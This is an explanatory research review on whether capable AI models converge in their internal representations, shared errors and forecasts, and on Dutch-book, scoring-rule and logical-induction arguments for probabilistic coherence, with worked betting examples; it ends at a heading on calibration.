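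Early in training, the predictors were usually less alike than the vision models that fed them. By the tenth pass through the data, their similarity had often risen again, although they had not generally become more like their own vision models. This suggests that learning to predict the same world made them more alike, but they also shared a design and training data, and their similarity did not keep rising with longer training. The predictor fed by ResNet, an older kind of vision network, stayed different. Li and colleagues attribute this to ResNet's architecture, but this predictor was also the worst planner on every task except the maze, so its lower capability could be part of the reason.

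They also stitched the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another. In the maze, the six combinations succeeded in 72 to 90 per cent of attempts. In a harder task with a wall, a combination of two good planners succeeded in 62 per cent. Two combinations that began with layers from a weaker planner succeeded in 2 and 0 per cent, although the same layers had worked in the maze.

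### The same picture from different networks

Two networks can behave identically on every possible input and still have different representations. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every input. One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing which ones would have offspring. The researchers trained the other by stochastic gradient descent to copy that picture.

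Each neuron's activity across all the pixels also forms a picture, which shows how the network builds the skull. Left-right symmetry appears early in the bred network and persists through its layers, but in the trained network it appears only at the final output. Changing one weight in the bred network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while changing one in the trained network distorted the picture.

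Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation *fractured* because it handles one regularity, such as symmetry, with several separate mechanisms, and *entangled* because mechanisms that should be independent interfere with each other. They suspect that large models have the same problem. One of their examples is GPT-3, which added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly but got the total wrong for chickens, ducks and geese.

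This is only suggestive for large models, because the detailed evidence comes from tiny networks that each draw a single picture, and GPT-3 dates from 2020. The comparison is also between two very different ways of producing a network, whereas nearly all of today's large models come from gradient descent. Those models could therefore resemble one another and all be fractured. In that case, their similarity would partly reflect how people train them rather than the structure of the world.

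### How much the models share

A score from 1,024 items is also a weak test of whether models agree on fine distinctions. In a collection that small, the closest match to a photograph of a car may just be another car, so an image model and a language model easily agree. Among millions of items, the image model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption that names the same make. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found that the score for one language model and one image model, using ten neighbours, fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

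The score remained stable as the collection grew when the number of neighbours was kept at 1 per cent of the items. Shi and colleagues found the same stability on smaller collections. They argue that the fall comes at least partly from making a finer comparison, since the ten nearest items in a larger collection are much closer. That explains why the score changes, but Koepke and colleagues' main point still holds, because two identical representations would agree at every level of detail.

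Vague captions could also keep the scores low, so Koepke and colleagues gave language models descriptions of up to 500 words for each image. Agreement with image models rose with description length but levelled off at 100 to 250 words. Measured by the order of all distances, it reached only 51 to 58 per cent of the agreement among image models. Measured by CKA, which mostly reflects the broadest differences between images, it reached 83 to 92 per cent.

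Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share coarse categories but organise the details differently. However, their results show that some of the detail is shared too. When they compared only images of the same kind of object, agreement between vision and language models on the order of distances was 77 to 85 per cent as high as agreement between vision models.

As language models become more capable, their similarity to image models may also be rising more slowly. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, including many newer than those in the original study. When they ranked the models by science, mathematics, general knowledge or logic tests, similarity to image models levelled off among the newer ones. The earlier upward trend partly continued when they ranked the models by text prediction or commonsense tests. The study kept the image models fixed, so similarity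 might rise further with better image models.

The best-established form of convergence is therefore agreement on which items in a collection are relatively close together. Vision and language models agree on this far more than chance, and in the original study, more capable models agreed more. The agreement is still modest, even among 1,024 items. Agreement on exact distances is much weaker, and it is unsettled whether the overall layout converges.

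## Do capable models reason alike and make the same mistakes?

Two models that represent the same items as similar may still answer the same question differently. Answers are easier to compare than internal activity because researchers can collect them even from models whose weights are private. But good models agree largely because they are right, so researchers can learn little from agreement alone about what else the models share.

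### Agreement that chance would produce

Suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of 1,000 four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, they agree on about 653 questions. The table compares this pair with a second hypothetical pair that is equally accurate but whose errors overlap.

| Outcome | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
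|---|---|---|
| Both right | 640 | 680 |
| Only one right | 320 | 240 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 13 | 60 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 27 | 20 |

Total agreement rises only from 653 to 740, but the number of identical wrong answers, which the truth does not explain, more than quadruples.

There are several ways to put a number on the overlap. The simplest is the rate of agreement when both models err, which is 60 out of 80, or 75 per cent, against 33 per cent by chance. *Error correlation* considers only whether each answer is right or wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the standard formula that connects it to the chance that both models err:

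P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates and ρ is the correlation. Here 0.08 = 0.04 + 0.16ρ, so ρ is 0.25. *Chance-corrected agreement* is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be, (0.740 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), which is also 0.25. If only 20 of the 80 shared errors had been identical, ρ would still be 0.25, but the chance-corrected agreement would fall to 0.13.

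Models can get such scores without having influenced each other. Suppose both models always answer half the questions correctly because they are easy, and each independently has a 60 per cent chance of answering each of the others correctly. Each model is then 80 per cent accurate, and both are wrong on 80 questions, as in the table. Difficulty alone produces an error correlation of 0.25. Difficulty alone would not make 60 of the 80 shared errors identical, but a tempting wrong option on each question could. If 86 per cent of the wrong answers to each question go to one option, the two models will give the same wrong answer on 75 per cent of their shared errors.

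### Do more accurate models share more errors?

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure chance-corrected agreement using the probabilities that models give to every option. If one model gives two options 49 and 51 per cent and another gives them 51 and 49, they choose different answers but hardly disagree. The observed agreement on a question is therefore

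Σ p₁(o)p₂(o), summed over the options o,

which is the chance that the models would agree if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. The agreement expected by chance comes from the same calculation as in the table, with a model's average probability for the correct option in place of its accuracy.

They applied the measure to 130 language models on two collections of difficult multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy on both collections and in all 14 subjects of the larger one, MMLU-Pro.

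Growing confidence alone could produce such a trend. Two identical models score 0 if they give 50 per cent to each side of every yes-or-no question, and 1 if they are certain of every answer. But similarity also rose when Goel and colleagues counted only each model's top answer, so confidence can't be the whole explanation.

Goel and colleagues also made a preliminary check of three possible causes. Similarity was only slightly higher on the hardest questions, which suggests that difficulty is not the main cause. The trend was steeper among models fine-tuned to follow instructions, perhaps because their developers used similar examples. To test the effect of architecture, they compared Meta's Llama 3.1 with two Falcon3 models, one a transformer and the other built on a different design called Mamba. The transformer's similarity to Llama was 0.04 and Mamba's was 0.02 for the base models, compared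 with 0.17 and 0.07 for the instruction-tuned versions. They conclude that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning. The increase after fine-tuning supports this, but architecture could also explain some of the gap between 0.17 and 0.07.

This matches the trend that Kim and colleagues found in agreement on wrong answers. Among the 349 open models on one leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the rate of such agreement was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent for random picking. Sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points on that leaderboard, but only 2.2 on another with 71 models. In their regression, a pair in which both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed more often than an average pair, by about 5 points on the larger leaderboard and about 14 on the smaller one.

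Both studies assume that unrelated models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the truth and that more accurate models may choose these more often. A weak model might choose any of three wrong options, while a better one rules out the two absurd ones and chooses the plausible one. Two such models would make more identical errors as they improved, even if they had nothing in common except their improving accuracy.

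It would help to compare shared errors against a baseline that accounts for some wrong answers being more common than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 models' answers to estimate how often two wrong answers to the same question would coincide. This shows whether a pair shares more errors than models usually do, but not why models in general choose the same wrong answers, because the comparison subtracts whatever they all have in common.

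### Models of 2026

Newer models from different developers still share many errors. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 15 models from nine developers, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a mix of fairly easy benchmarks, the average error correlation was 0.53 within model families and 0.46 between them. On the harder MMLU-Pro, it was 0.40 within families and 0.38 between them.

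Chen also gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and every model got the same 17 wrong, or 5.2 per cent. A statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3 per cent. Pairwise correlations therefore understate how often all the models fail together. With only 17 cases, though, a few faulty answer keys could account for much of the difference.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied models that judge which of two responses is better. On RewardBench, a standard test for such judges, the errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and a weaker open-weight one was only 0.07. This fits the trend that Goel and colleagues found, but unequal accuracy also limits how high the correlation can be. If one judge errs on 5 per cent of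 items and another on 30 per cent, their correlation can't exceed 0.35, even if the weaker judge repeats every error the stronger one makes.

The result also depends on the test. On a second test, about the safety of responses, the leading models lost most of their advantage in accuracy. The Gemini judges were about as correlated as the open-weight ones (0.32 against 0.29), while the group of GPT, Claude and Grok judges remained clearly more correlated. The experiment does not identify the cause.

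Gorbett and colleagues asked 15 open-weight models from five families to judge whether claims were true. They also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. With one kind of probe, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 between them. Both probes accepted 9.8 per cent of false claims within families and 8.9 per cent between them. With another kind of probe, the share was slightly higher between families. Much of this overlap comes from the error rates themselves, so a small drop in correlation has little effect on it.

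### Forecasting errors

Questions about the future are a useful test because their answers cannot be in a model's training data unless the model is newer than the event. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77. Spiro contrasts this with the 0.1 to 0.3 that an earlier study reported among human forecasters.

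Some of the questions had resolved before the models' training ended. Spiro excluded a question as probably leaked if all three models were right with more than 95 per cent confidence. This removed 27 per cent of the questions, and the correlation across the remaining 414 was 0.78. The filter misses answers that leaked to only one or two models, but the result doesn't suggest that leakage raised the correlation.

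A more serious problem is the definition of error, which is the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. If an event happens, a forecast of 60 per cent has an error of −0.4 and one of 70 per cent has an error of −0.3. If it does not, the errors are 0.6 and 0.7. The shared outcome moves both errors together, whatever the forecasters have in common. For two forecasters whose forecasts are unrelated to each other and to the outcomes, and vary equally, the error correlation is

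V(outcome) / (V(outcome) + V(forecast)),

where V is the variance. If half the events happen, V(outcome) is 0.25. Two people who pick random forecasts with a standard deviation of 0.2 would then have an error correlation of 0.25/0.29, or 0.86.

The three models did better than random, so this formula does not describe them exactly. But it shows that a correlation of 0.77 is poor evidence that the models forecast in the same way. The human figures also come from different questions. A fairer test would give people and models the same questions and compare their forecasts separately for events that happened and events that did not.

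The direction of the errors is somewhat more informative, since all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. This may be a shared bias, but forecasters who keep their estimates close to 50 per cent will also overestimate it if most of the events do not happen.

### The same answer by different routes

Even an identical mistake need not come from identical reasoning. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. One model may say that the ball costs 10 cents because it subtracts $1 from $1.10, and another because it remembers people giving that answer. (The ball costs 5 cents.)

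Usama and Chang used CKA, without null correction, to measure how similar their models' internal representations were on the 800 reasoning problems, which cover mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. They report three results that count against shared reasoning.

Representations were more alike on problems that most models got wrong. The average similarity score was 0.897 on problems that at most four of 14 models solved, and 0.830 on those that at least ten solved. If models converged because they got things right, their representations should be more alike on the easier problems. The pattern was clear for science and misconceptions but almost absent for common sense, where the difference was 0.007. In mathematics it reversed, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed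 must work alike. They proposed this explanation after seeing the data, and it still needs to be tested separately.

Similarity also fell sharply between earlier and later layers. Usama and Chang divided each network at the layer where a probe could first predict whether the model would answer correctly. The average score was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They interpret this to mean that models encode a question similarly but then produce their answers differently. The size of the fall is uncertain, because another analysis in the same paper gives 0.917 for deep layers. Both stages also occur while the model processes the question's last token, before it writes anything, so the result is weak evidence about reasoning written out over many steps.

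The shared information appears to have only a small effect on answers. A probe trained on one model correctly predicted whether another would be right 66 per cent of the time, only slightly better than the 63 per cent from always guessing the more common result. Removing the directions that the probe relied on changed 1.5 per cent of answers when the test used only the five problems that all 14 models had solved, and 5.5 per cent when it used 224 problems. However, because the probe barely beat guessing, it may have missed the information that affects answers.

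Gorbett and colleagues, by contrast, found that models' mistakes overlap about as much inside the networks as in their text. When probes and written answers were made to accept equally many claims, the average error correlation was 0.28 for the probes and 0.25 for the answers. Training the probes on similar labelled claims may have added to the overlap. The two studies are compatible, because late layers can differ in overall layout and still contain a signal that is wrong on the same questions.

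### Similar ideas in different words

To compare answers to open-ended questions, researchers usually turn each one into an *embedding*, a vector meant to capture its meaning. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026), the re-examination of *Artificial Hivemind* that Parikh mentions, found that much of the similarity between these vectors comes from the answers sharing a prompt. But when 15 models from three companies wrote 750 metaphors for time, 80.5 per cent compared it to a river. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics tested, and without human responses to the same prompt, it is unclear how unusual this agreement is.

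Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, used 25 measures of text on 18 models. For each one, they compared the average distance between responses from different models (D_inter), from the same model (D_intra) and from random pairs across all prompts (D_random):

N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra).

The models mostly expressed similar ideas in different words. An N of 1 means that responses from two different models differ no more than two responses from the same model. N was 0.91 for embeddings, but 0.34 for a measure of shared word sequences and about 0.1 for the way responses open and close.

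To study change over time, the researchers took one model a year from each of five open-weight families between 2024 and 2026. Responses from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while responses from different models grew further apart on 14 of 21. The distance between embeddings fell by 10 per cent, but it rose by 9.6 per cent when the researchers matched responses sentence by sentence. Models became more alike in their use of lists and less alike in vocabulary and closing remarks.

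So whether models' writing appears to be converging depends on the measure. There is some reason to prefer the sentence-by-sentence comparison, because its correlation with people's ratings of how similar two responses were in meaning was 0.61, against 0.42 for embeddings. But the models were mostly small, and their sizes and architectures changed between years, so greater capability may not have driven these trends.

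### Where shared mistakes come from

Models can make the same mistakes without having read the same text. One reason is that they learn about the same world. In most countries the largest city is the capital, so a learner that relies on this pattern will name Sydney as the capital of Australia. Better learners may also share the most plausible errors, as in the example of the absurd options.

Other errors look more like shared habits. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged the same items and were all wrong on 5.1 per cent of them. In about half of these cases they chose "contradiction", although it was the right label for only 16.5 per cent of items. The models may have learned to apply that label too readily, or the people who labelled the items may have used a stricter definition of contradiction.

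Post-training is one possible source of such habits. Qiu and colleagues followed two open training pipelines and found that the distance between their models' embeddings fell from 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.172 after training on preferences between answers. Models may also pick up these habits from human writing. Before ChatGPT appeared, Metaculus forecasters tended to err on the same topics as Spiro's three models, with a correlation of 0.87. The forecasters could not have copied this pattern from ChatGPT, so the models may have learned it from people. But the correlation is based on only five topics, and some topics may be harder for everyone to forecast.

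Copying is the most likely explanation for a few cases of extreme agreement between models. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public statement connecting the two models. Undisclosed copying could also be more widespread, which would make models from different developers less independent than they seem.

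The best evidence that training history matters comes from Tieman and Markou's comparison of how models write. They compressed pairs of responses to open-ended chat prompts, because texts with common patterns take up less space when compressed together, and subtracted what the texts' length and mix of characters would predict. Pairs of models that differed more by this measure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, even after controls for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The average partial correlation was a modest −0.22. Common training data or copying would explain why models with similar writing patterns also choose the same wrong answers to unrelated questions, which learning about the same world does not readily explain.

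This helps to explain why some pairs of models share more errors than others, but not why nearly all pairs share so many. To explain that, researchers would have to train capable models on sets of text that don't overlap and compare their mistakes.

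## Do Dutch-book arguments force capable agents to agree?

Shared data and training methods can make models alike, but agents might also become alike because irrationality leads to losses. In the 1920s and 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that people whose probabilities violate the probability axioms will accept bets that together lose money whatever happens. If capable agents learn to avoid such losses, they will all come to obey the same axioms, but they can still hold opposite beliefs.

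### A certain loss on the weather

The argument treats a probability as a fair price for a bet. An agent who gives rain a probability of 0.6 should be willing to buy or sell, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. Suppose the same agent gives a probability of 0.5 to no rain. A bookie sells the agent one ticket on rain and one on no rain, for $1.10 in total. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the agent gets back $1 and loses 10 cents whether or not it rains. If the two probabilities added up to 0.9 instead, the bookie would buy both tickets from the agent for 90 cents and collect $1.

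De Finetti's theorem covers any finite set of events. As stated in *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026), the theorem is that a set of probabilities is coherent if and only if no Dutch book exists against it. So an agent is exposed to a sure loss exactly when it is incoherent. Kemeny and Lehman independently proved in 1955 that coherent agents avoid such losses. The philosopher Alan Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, stresses that the argument needs this result, because a sure loss is a reason to obey the probability axioms only if obeying them avoids the loss.

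Andrews and Sarkar measure incoherence by the largest profit that a bookie can guarantee per dollar of total stakes. For the agent above it is 5 cents, because each of the two tickets has a stake of a dollar. This number also measures how far the probabilities are from being coherent. Moving each by 0.05, to 0.55 and 0.45, is the smallest equal change that removes the Dutch book.

### Betting on a change of mind

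A related argument supports Bayes' rule, under which an agent who learns E should give A the new probability P(A and E)/P(E), calculated from the old probabilities. David Lewis showed that an agent who plans to update in any other way will accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money. Paul Teller first published the argument in 1973.

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of dark clouds tomorrow morning, and a 40 per cent chance of both clouds and rain. The probability of rain given clouds is then 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. But if clouds appear, the agent plans to give rain a probability of only 0.6. A bookie can exploit this in three steps:

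1. Today, the bookie sells the agent a ticket for 80 cents that pays $1 if it rains, with a full refund if no clouds appear.
2. The bookie also sells the agent, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays 20 cents if clouds appear.
3. If clouds do appear, the bookie buys back the rain ticket for 60 cents, which the agent now considers fair.

If the morning is clear, the agent gets the refund and loses 10 cents on the cloud ticket. If it is cloudy, the agent loses 20 cents on the rain ticket and makes 10 cents on the cloud ticket. Either way, the agent is 10 cents poorer.

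Fewer philosophers accept this argument than the Dutch-book argument about probabilities at a single time. David Christensen objects that a person's beliefs today and tomorrow need not be consistent with each other, just as a husband's and wife's need not be. A couple who disagree about the weather can also accept bets that together guarantee a loss, even if neither is irrational.

### Declining the bets

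An agent can avoid the loss by refusing to bet. Ramsey's answer, which Brian Skyrms later developed, is that the loss only illustrates an inconsistency that exists whether or not anyone bets. A ticket that pays $1 if it rains and a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't are together worth exactly $1, so an agent who would pay $1.10 for the pair values a guaranteed dollar at both $1 and $1.10.

This answer assumes what Hájek calls the *package principle*, that a set of bets is worth the sum of what each bet is worth alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of someone who has $4 and needs $2 for the bus. This person might risk $2 on either of two bets but refuse to take both, because losing both would mean walking home. Defenders can avoid the problem by measuring the stakes in utility instead of money. But Hájek points out that the usual way of defining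 utility already shows that an agent with consistent preferences acts on coherent probabilities, so the Dutch book argument would be redundant.

Hájek also observed that incoherent agents can make a sure profit. If a careless bookie buys both weather tickets at the agent's prices of 60 and 50 cents, the agent receives $1.10 and pays out $1. Hájek calls the corresponding argument for violating the axioms the "Czech Book Argument". That argument fails once agents accept favourable bets as well as fair ones, because a coherent agent with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 would also sell the tickets at those prices and make the same 10 cents. Incoherence therefore brings sure losses without any extra sure gains.

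The betting argument seems most relevant to agents that have to quote prices to opponents who want to profit from them, such as a program that trades on a prediction market. A language model that answers separate users' questions about the weather faces much less pressure, because no single user collects all its answers and bets against them.

### Accuracy without betting

In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce offered an argument for coherence that doesn't involve money. It uses *scoring rules*, which penalise a forecast once the outcome is known. A rule is *proper* if forecasters always minimise their expected penalty by reporting the probability they really believe. The best-known proper rule is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

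Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, give the example of someone who believes that an event has a 60 per cent chance. If this person reports 0.6, the expected Brier penalty is

0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24.

Reporting 0.65 raises the expected penalty to 0.2425. If the penalty were the absolute difference instead of its square, reporting 0.65 would lower the expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47. That rule would reward exaggeration, so it is not proper.

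Predd and colleagues prove that for every incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast gets a lower penalty in every possible outcome. For a coherent forecast, no other forecast does at least as well in every outcome. Both results hold for any continuous proper scoring rule and any finite list of events. The table applies the Brier score to the agent who gave rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain 0.5, and to three coherent forecasters.

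| Rain | No rain | Coherent? | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.50 | No | 0.410 | 0.610 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | Yes | 0.405 | 0.605 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | Yes | 0.020 | 1.620 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | Yes | 1.620 | 0.020 |

The agent could have lowered its Brier penalty by 0.005, whether or not it rained, by forecasting 0.55 and 0.45. Each forecast is a point on a plane, with the probability of rain on one axis and of no rain on the other. The coherent forecasts form the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), whose ends are the two possible outcomes. The Brier penalty is the squared distance from the forecast to the actual outcome. Moving from a point off the line to the nearest point on it brings the forecast closer to both ends, by Pythagoras' theorem.

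The argument depends on how one measures accuracy. *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), also in the Stanford Encyclopedia, describes an objection by Ben Levinstein. How much it matters to be right about someone's wellbeing may depend on whether you meet them and fall in love. If the weight of a question varies with the outcome, the accuracy score is no longer proper and the argument fails.

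Two agents who start with the same incoherent beliefs could also become coherent and still disagree if they use different scoring rules to correct those beliefs. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) gives conditions under which exactly one coherent forecast is nearest to a given incoherent one, but which forecast is nearest depends on the rule. For example, if an agent assigns probability 0.9 to rain and 0.5 to no rain, the nearest coherent forecast is 0.70 and 0.30 under the Brier score, but 0.75 and 0.25 under the logarithmic score, which is also a proper rule.

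### Coherent agents with opposite beliefs

The last two forecasters in the table hold opposite beliefs, and neither argument gives either of them a reason to change. No bookie can guarantee a profit from either one alone, and neither forecast beats the other in both kinds of weather. Coherence constrains how an agent's beliefs fit together but leaves their content almost entirely open. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150 per cent and is still perfectly coherent.

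An incoherent agent could always have done better with some coherent forecast, but other coherent forecasts may be much worse. If it rains, the forecast of 0.10 for rain and 0.90 for no rain gets about four times the penalty of the incoherent forecast.

A bookie can still profit from two coherent agents who disagree. Before the first toss of the bent coin, Ana gave heads a probability of 0.50 and Ben gave it 0.83. A bookie could buy a ticket on heads from Ana for 50 cents and sell an identical one to Ben for 83 cents, making 33 cents however the coin lands. Ana and Ben together lose that money, like Christensen's couple, but neither holds bets that are certain to lose. If they shared a bank account, they would have a reason to quote the same price. That reason might apply to copies of one AI system that trade for the same company, but not to systems with separate owners.

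The argument about updating does not require Ana and Ben to start with the same prior either, though Bayes' rule brings their forecasts together as they see more of the same tosses.

Philosophers who want more agreement than this need another principle, such as the *uniqueness thesis*, which holds that any body of evidence makes exactly one set of probabilities rational. If it is true, fully rational agents with the same evidence must agree. But the thesis does not follow from coherence, and permissivists, who reject it, can accept everything that Ramsey, de Finetti and Joyce argued for.

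So Dutch-book and accuracy arguments support convergence on the form of beliefs, but not on priors. They give some reason to expect that capable agents will not think rain and wind together more likely than rain alone, but no reason to expect that the agents will agree on how likely rain is.

### Reasoners with limited time

Full coherence is also out of reach for any real agent. A hundred basic yes-or-no claims can be true or false in about 10³⁰ combinations, and an agent may also have beliefs about complicated claims built from them. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, notes that checking whether the probabilities assigned to such claims are coherent is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

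Coherence also requires certainty about every logical truth. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, a coherent agent must be as sure of this as of 1 + 1 = 2, even if it has never calculated the digit. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a weaker standard that a computer can meet.

Their reasoner sets a price on mathematical statements each day, while a separate process slowly proves theorems. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. A *trader* is a strategy for buying and selling shares at each day's prices. A trader exploits the reasoner if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited. A *logical inductor* is a reasoner that no efficiently computable trader can exploit. It may still lose some money, for instance to a trader with a built-in theorem that the reasoner has not yet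 learned.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist and give an algorithm for one. They call the algorithm impractical because it uses computing power inefficiently and most of its guarantees concern the long run.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) sketches why the prices must settle. If the price of a statement kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy at 40, sell at 60 and make 20 cents on every swing. Similar strategies, modelled on ordinary Dutch books, force the limiting prices to obey the probability axioms.

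Logical inductors agree on more than coherence alone would require, because proofs keep settling their bets. If they work from the same axioms, they all come to give probability 1 to statements the axioms prove and 0 to statements they refute. If no efficient method can predict late digits of π, every logical inductor also learns to give about a 10 per cent chance to a given late digit being a 7, before any proof settles it. If its probabilities for such digits stayed at another value, a trader could profit by betting on the true frequency.

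Logical inductors need not agree on statements that the axioms neither prove nor refute, such as the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets that standard set theory cannot settle. The limiting probability of such a statement must lie strictly between 0 and 1, but the standard does not determine its value. One logical inductor might settle on 30 per cent and another on 70, and no proof would show which probability was better.

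The same is true of a sequence of bits on which the axioms have no bearing. Each logical inductor must give every finite sequence at least a constant fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's prior gives it:

P(x) ≥ C·M(x).

The constant C can differ between logical inductors, so their forecasts can be very different early in the sequence, as with different choices of universal computer.

### Does training punish incoherence?

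A language model first learns by predicting the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the token that came next. This is the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule, so the model's expected loss is lowest when it gives each token its true probability in that context.

But the loss scores predictions about text, not the probabilities a model states about the world. Suppose weather websites usually give a 60 per cent chance of rain on similar mornings, while farming websites usually give a 50 per cent chance of a dry day. A perfect predictor of text would imitate both and quote the same losing prices as the agent above.

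Dragonevskiy proves a simple version of this. In the example, the training text comes from two equally common authors. One always asserts a claim, the other always denies it, and each usually writes in a recognisable style. If 80 per cent of the text in the first style comes from the author who asserts the claim, a perfect predictor gives the claim a probability of 80 per cent when the prompt is in that style and 20 per cent when it is in the other. Someone could buy a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true from the predictor for 20 cents using one style, then sell it back for 80 cents using the other, making 60 cents whether or not the claim is true. More data or a larger model would not remove the gap, because the predictions are already perfect.

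One could object that the model has made no mistake, because style in the training text is evidence about who is writing. Dragonevskiy accepts this but replies that a user's phrasing is not evidence about the claim itself. The result covers only the text-prediction phase, and post-training could narrow or widen the gap.

Developers could instead penalise incoherence directly. Andrews and Sarkar suggest using the guaranteed Dutch-book profit as a training signal, which would not require knowing how the events turned out. Dragonevskiy tried something similar when training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to judge factual claims. The loss included the profit a trader could guarantee by betting on a claim and its negation, or on the same claim in two question formats, one Russian and one English.

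On new claims, the typical profit from betting on a claim and its negation fell from 23.7 cents per dollar staked to 0.3 cents. However, two of the four runs became coherent but lost accuracy. Dragonevskiy found that a model could do this by giving every claim a probability of about 50 per cent, or by giving extreme probabilities that were consistent with each other but had little to do with the truth.

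Dragonevskiy then added a Brier penalty on claims whose truth was known and trained ten more models. Eight of them passed a stability test that had been chosen in advance. On average, the profit from negations fell to 0.15 cents, and the profit from changing the format fell from 9.7 to 4.1 cents. The models judged 84.8 per cent of new facts correctly, compared with 83.2 per cent for models trained without either penalty. The Brier penalty alone made the models more consistent on negations but not between formats, so the improvement between formats came from the Dutch-book penalty. The method was less reliable at 7 billion parameters, where one of four runs produced a model that judged facts about as well as guessing.

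The failed runs show that coherence does not determine what a model believes. A bookie cannot guarantee a profit against a model that gives 50 per cent to every claim and its negation, or against one that is always certain of the wrong answer. The Brier penalty ruled out both by tying the model's probabilities to known facts, and it would push different models toward the same answers on those facts. Where nobody knows the answer, developers can still penalise incoherence, but this will not make different models' probabilities match.

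## Are more capable models better calibrated and more coherent?

Calibration, unlike coherence, depends on how often the predicted events happen. If more capable models were better calibrated and more coherent, people could rely more on their probabilities.

### Scoring ten forecasts

To measure calibration, researchers group forecasts with similar probabilities and check how often the events in each group happened. Here is an invented example with ten forecasts:

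| Forecast | Number of forecasts | Events that happened | Frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 1 | 25% | 5 points |
| 90% | 6 | 4 | 67% | 23 points |

A *reliability diagram* plots the frequency in each group against the forecast, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. Here the first point is just above the diagonal and the second is well below it. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap, weighted by the number of forecasts in each group:

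0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.233 = 0.16.

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get an error above zero in a sample this small, because four forecasts of 20 per cent can't come true exactly 20 per cent of the time. The error also depends on where the boundaries between groups fall.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that a forecaster can also get a perfect calibration score without knowing anything about individual events. Five of the ten events happened, so a forecaster who gave each one a 50 per cent chance would have a calibration error of zero. The original forecaster has a slightly better Brier score (0.242 against 0.25) because they at least separated likely events from unlikely ones.

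### Two kinds of confidence

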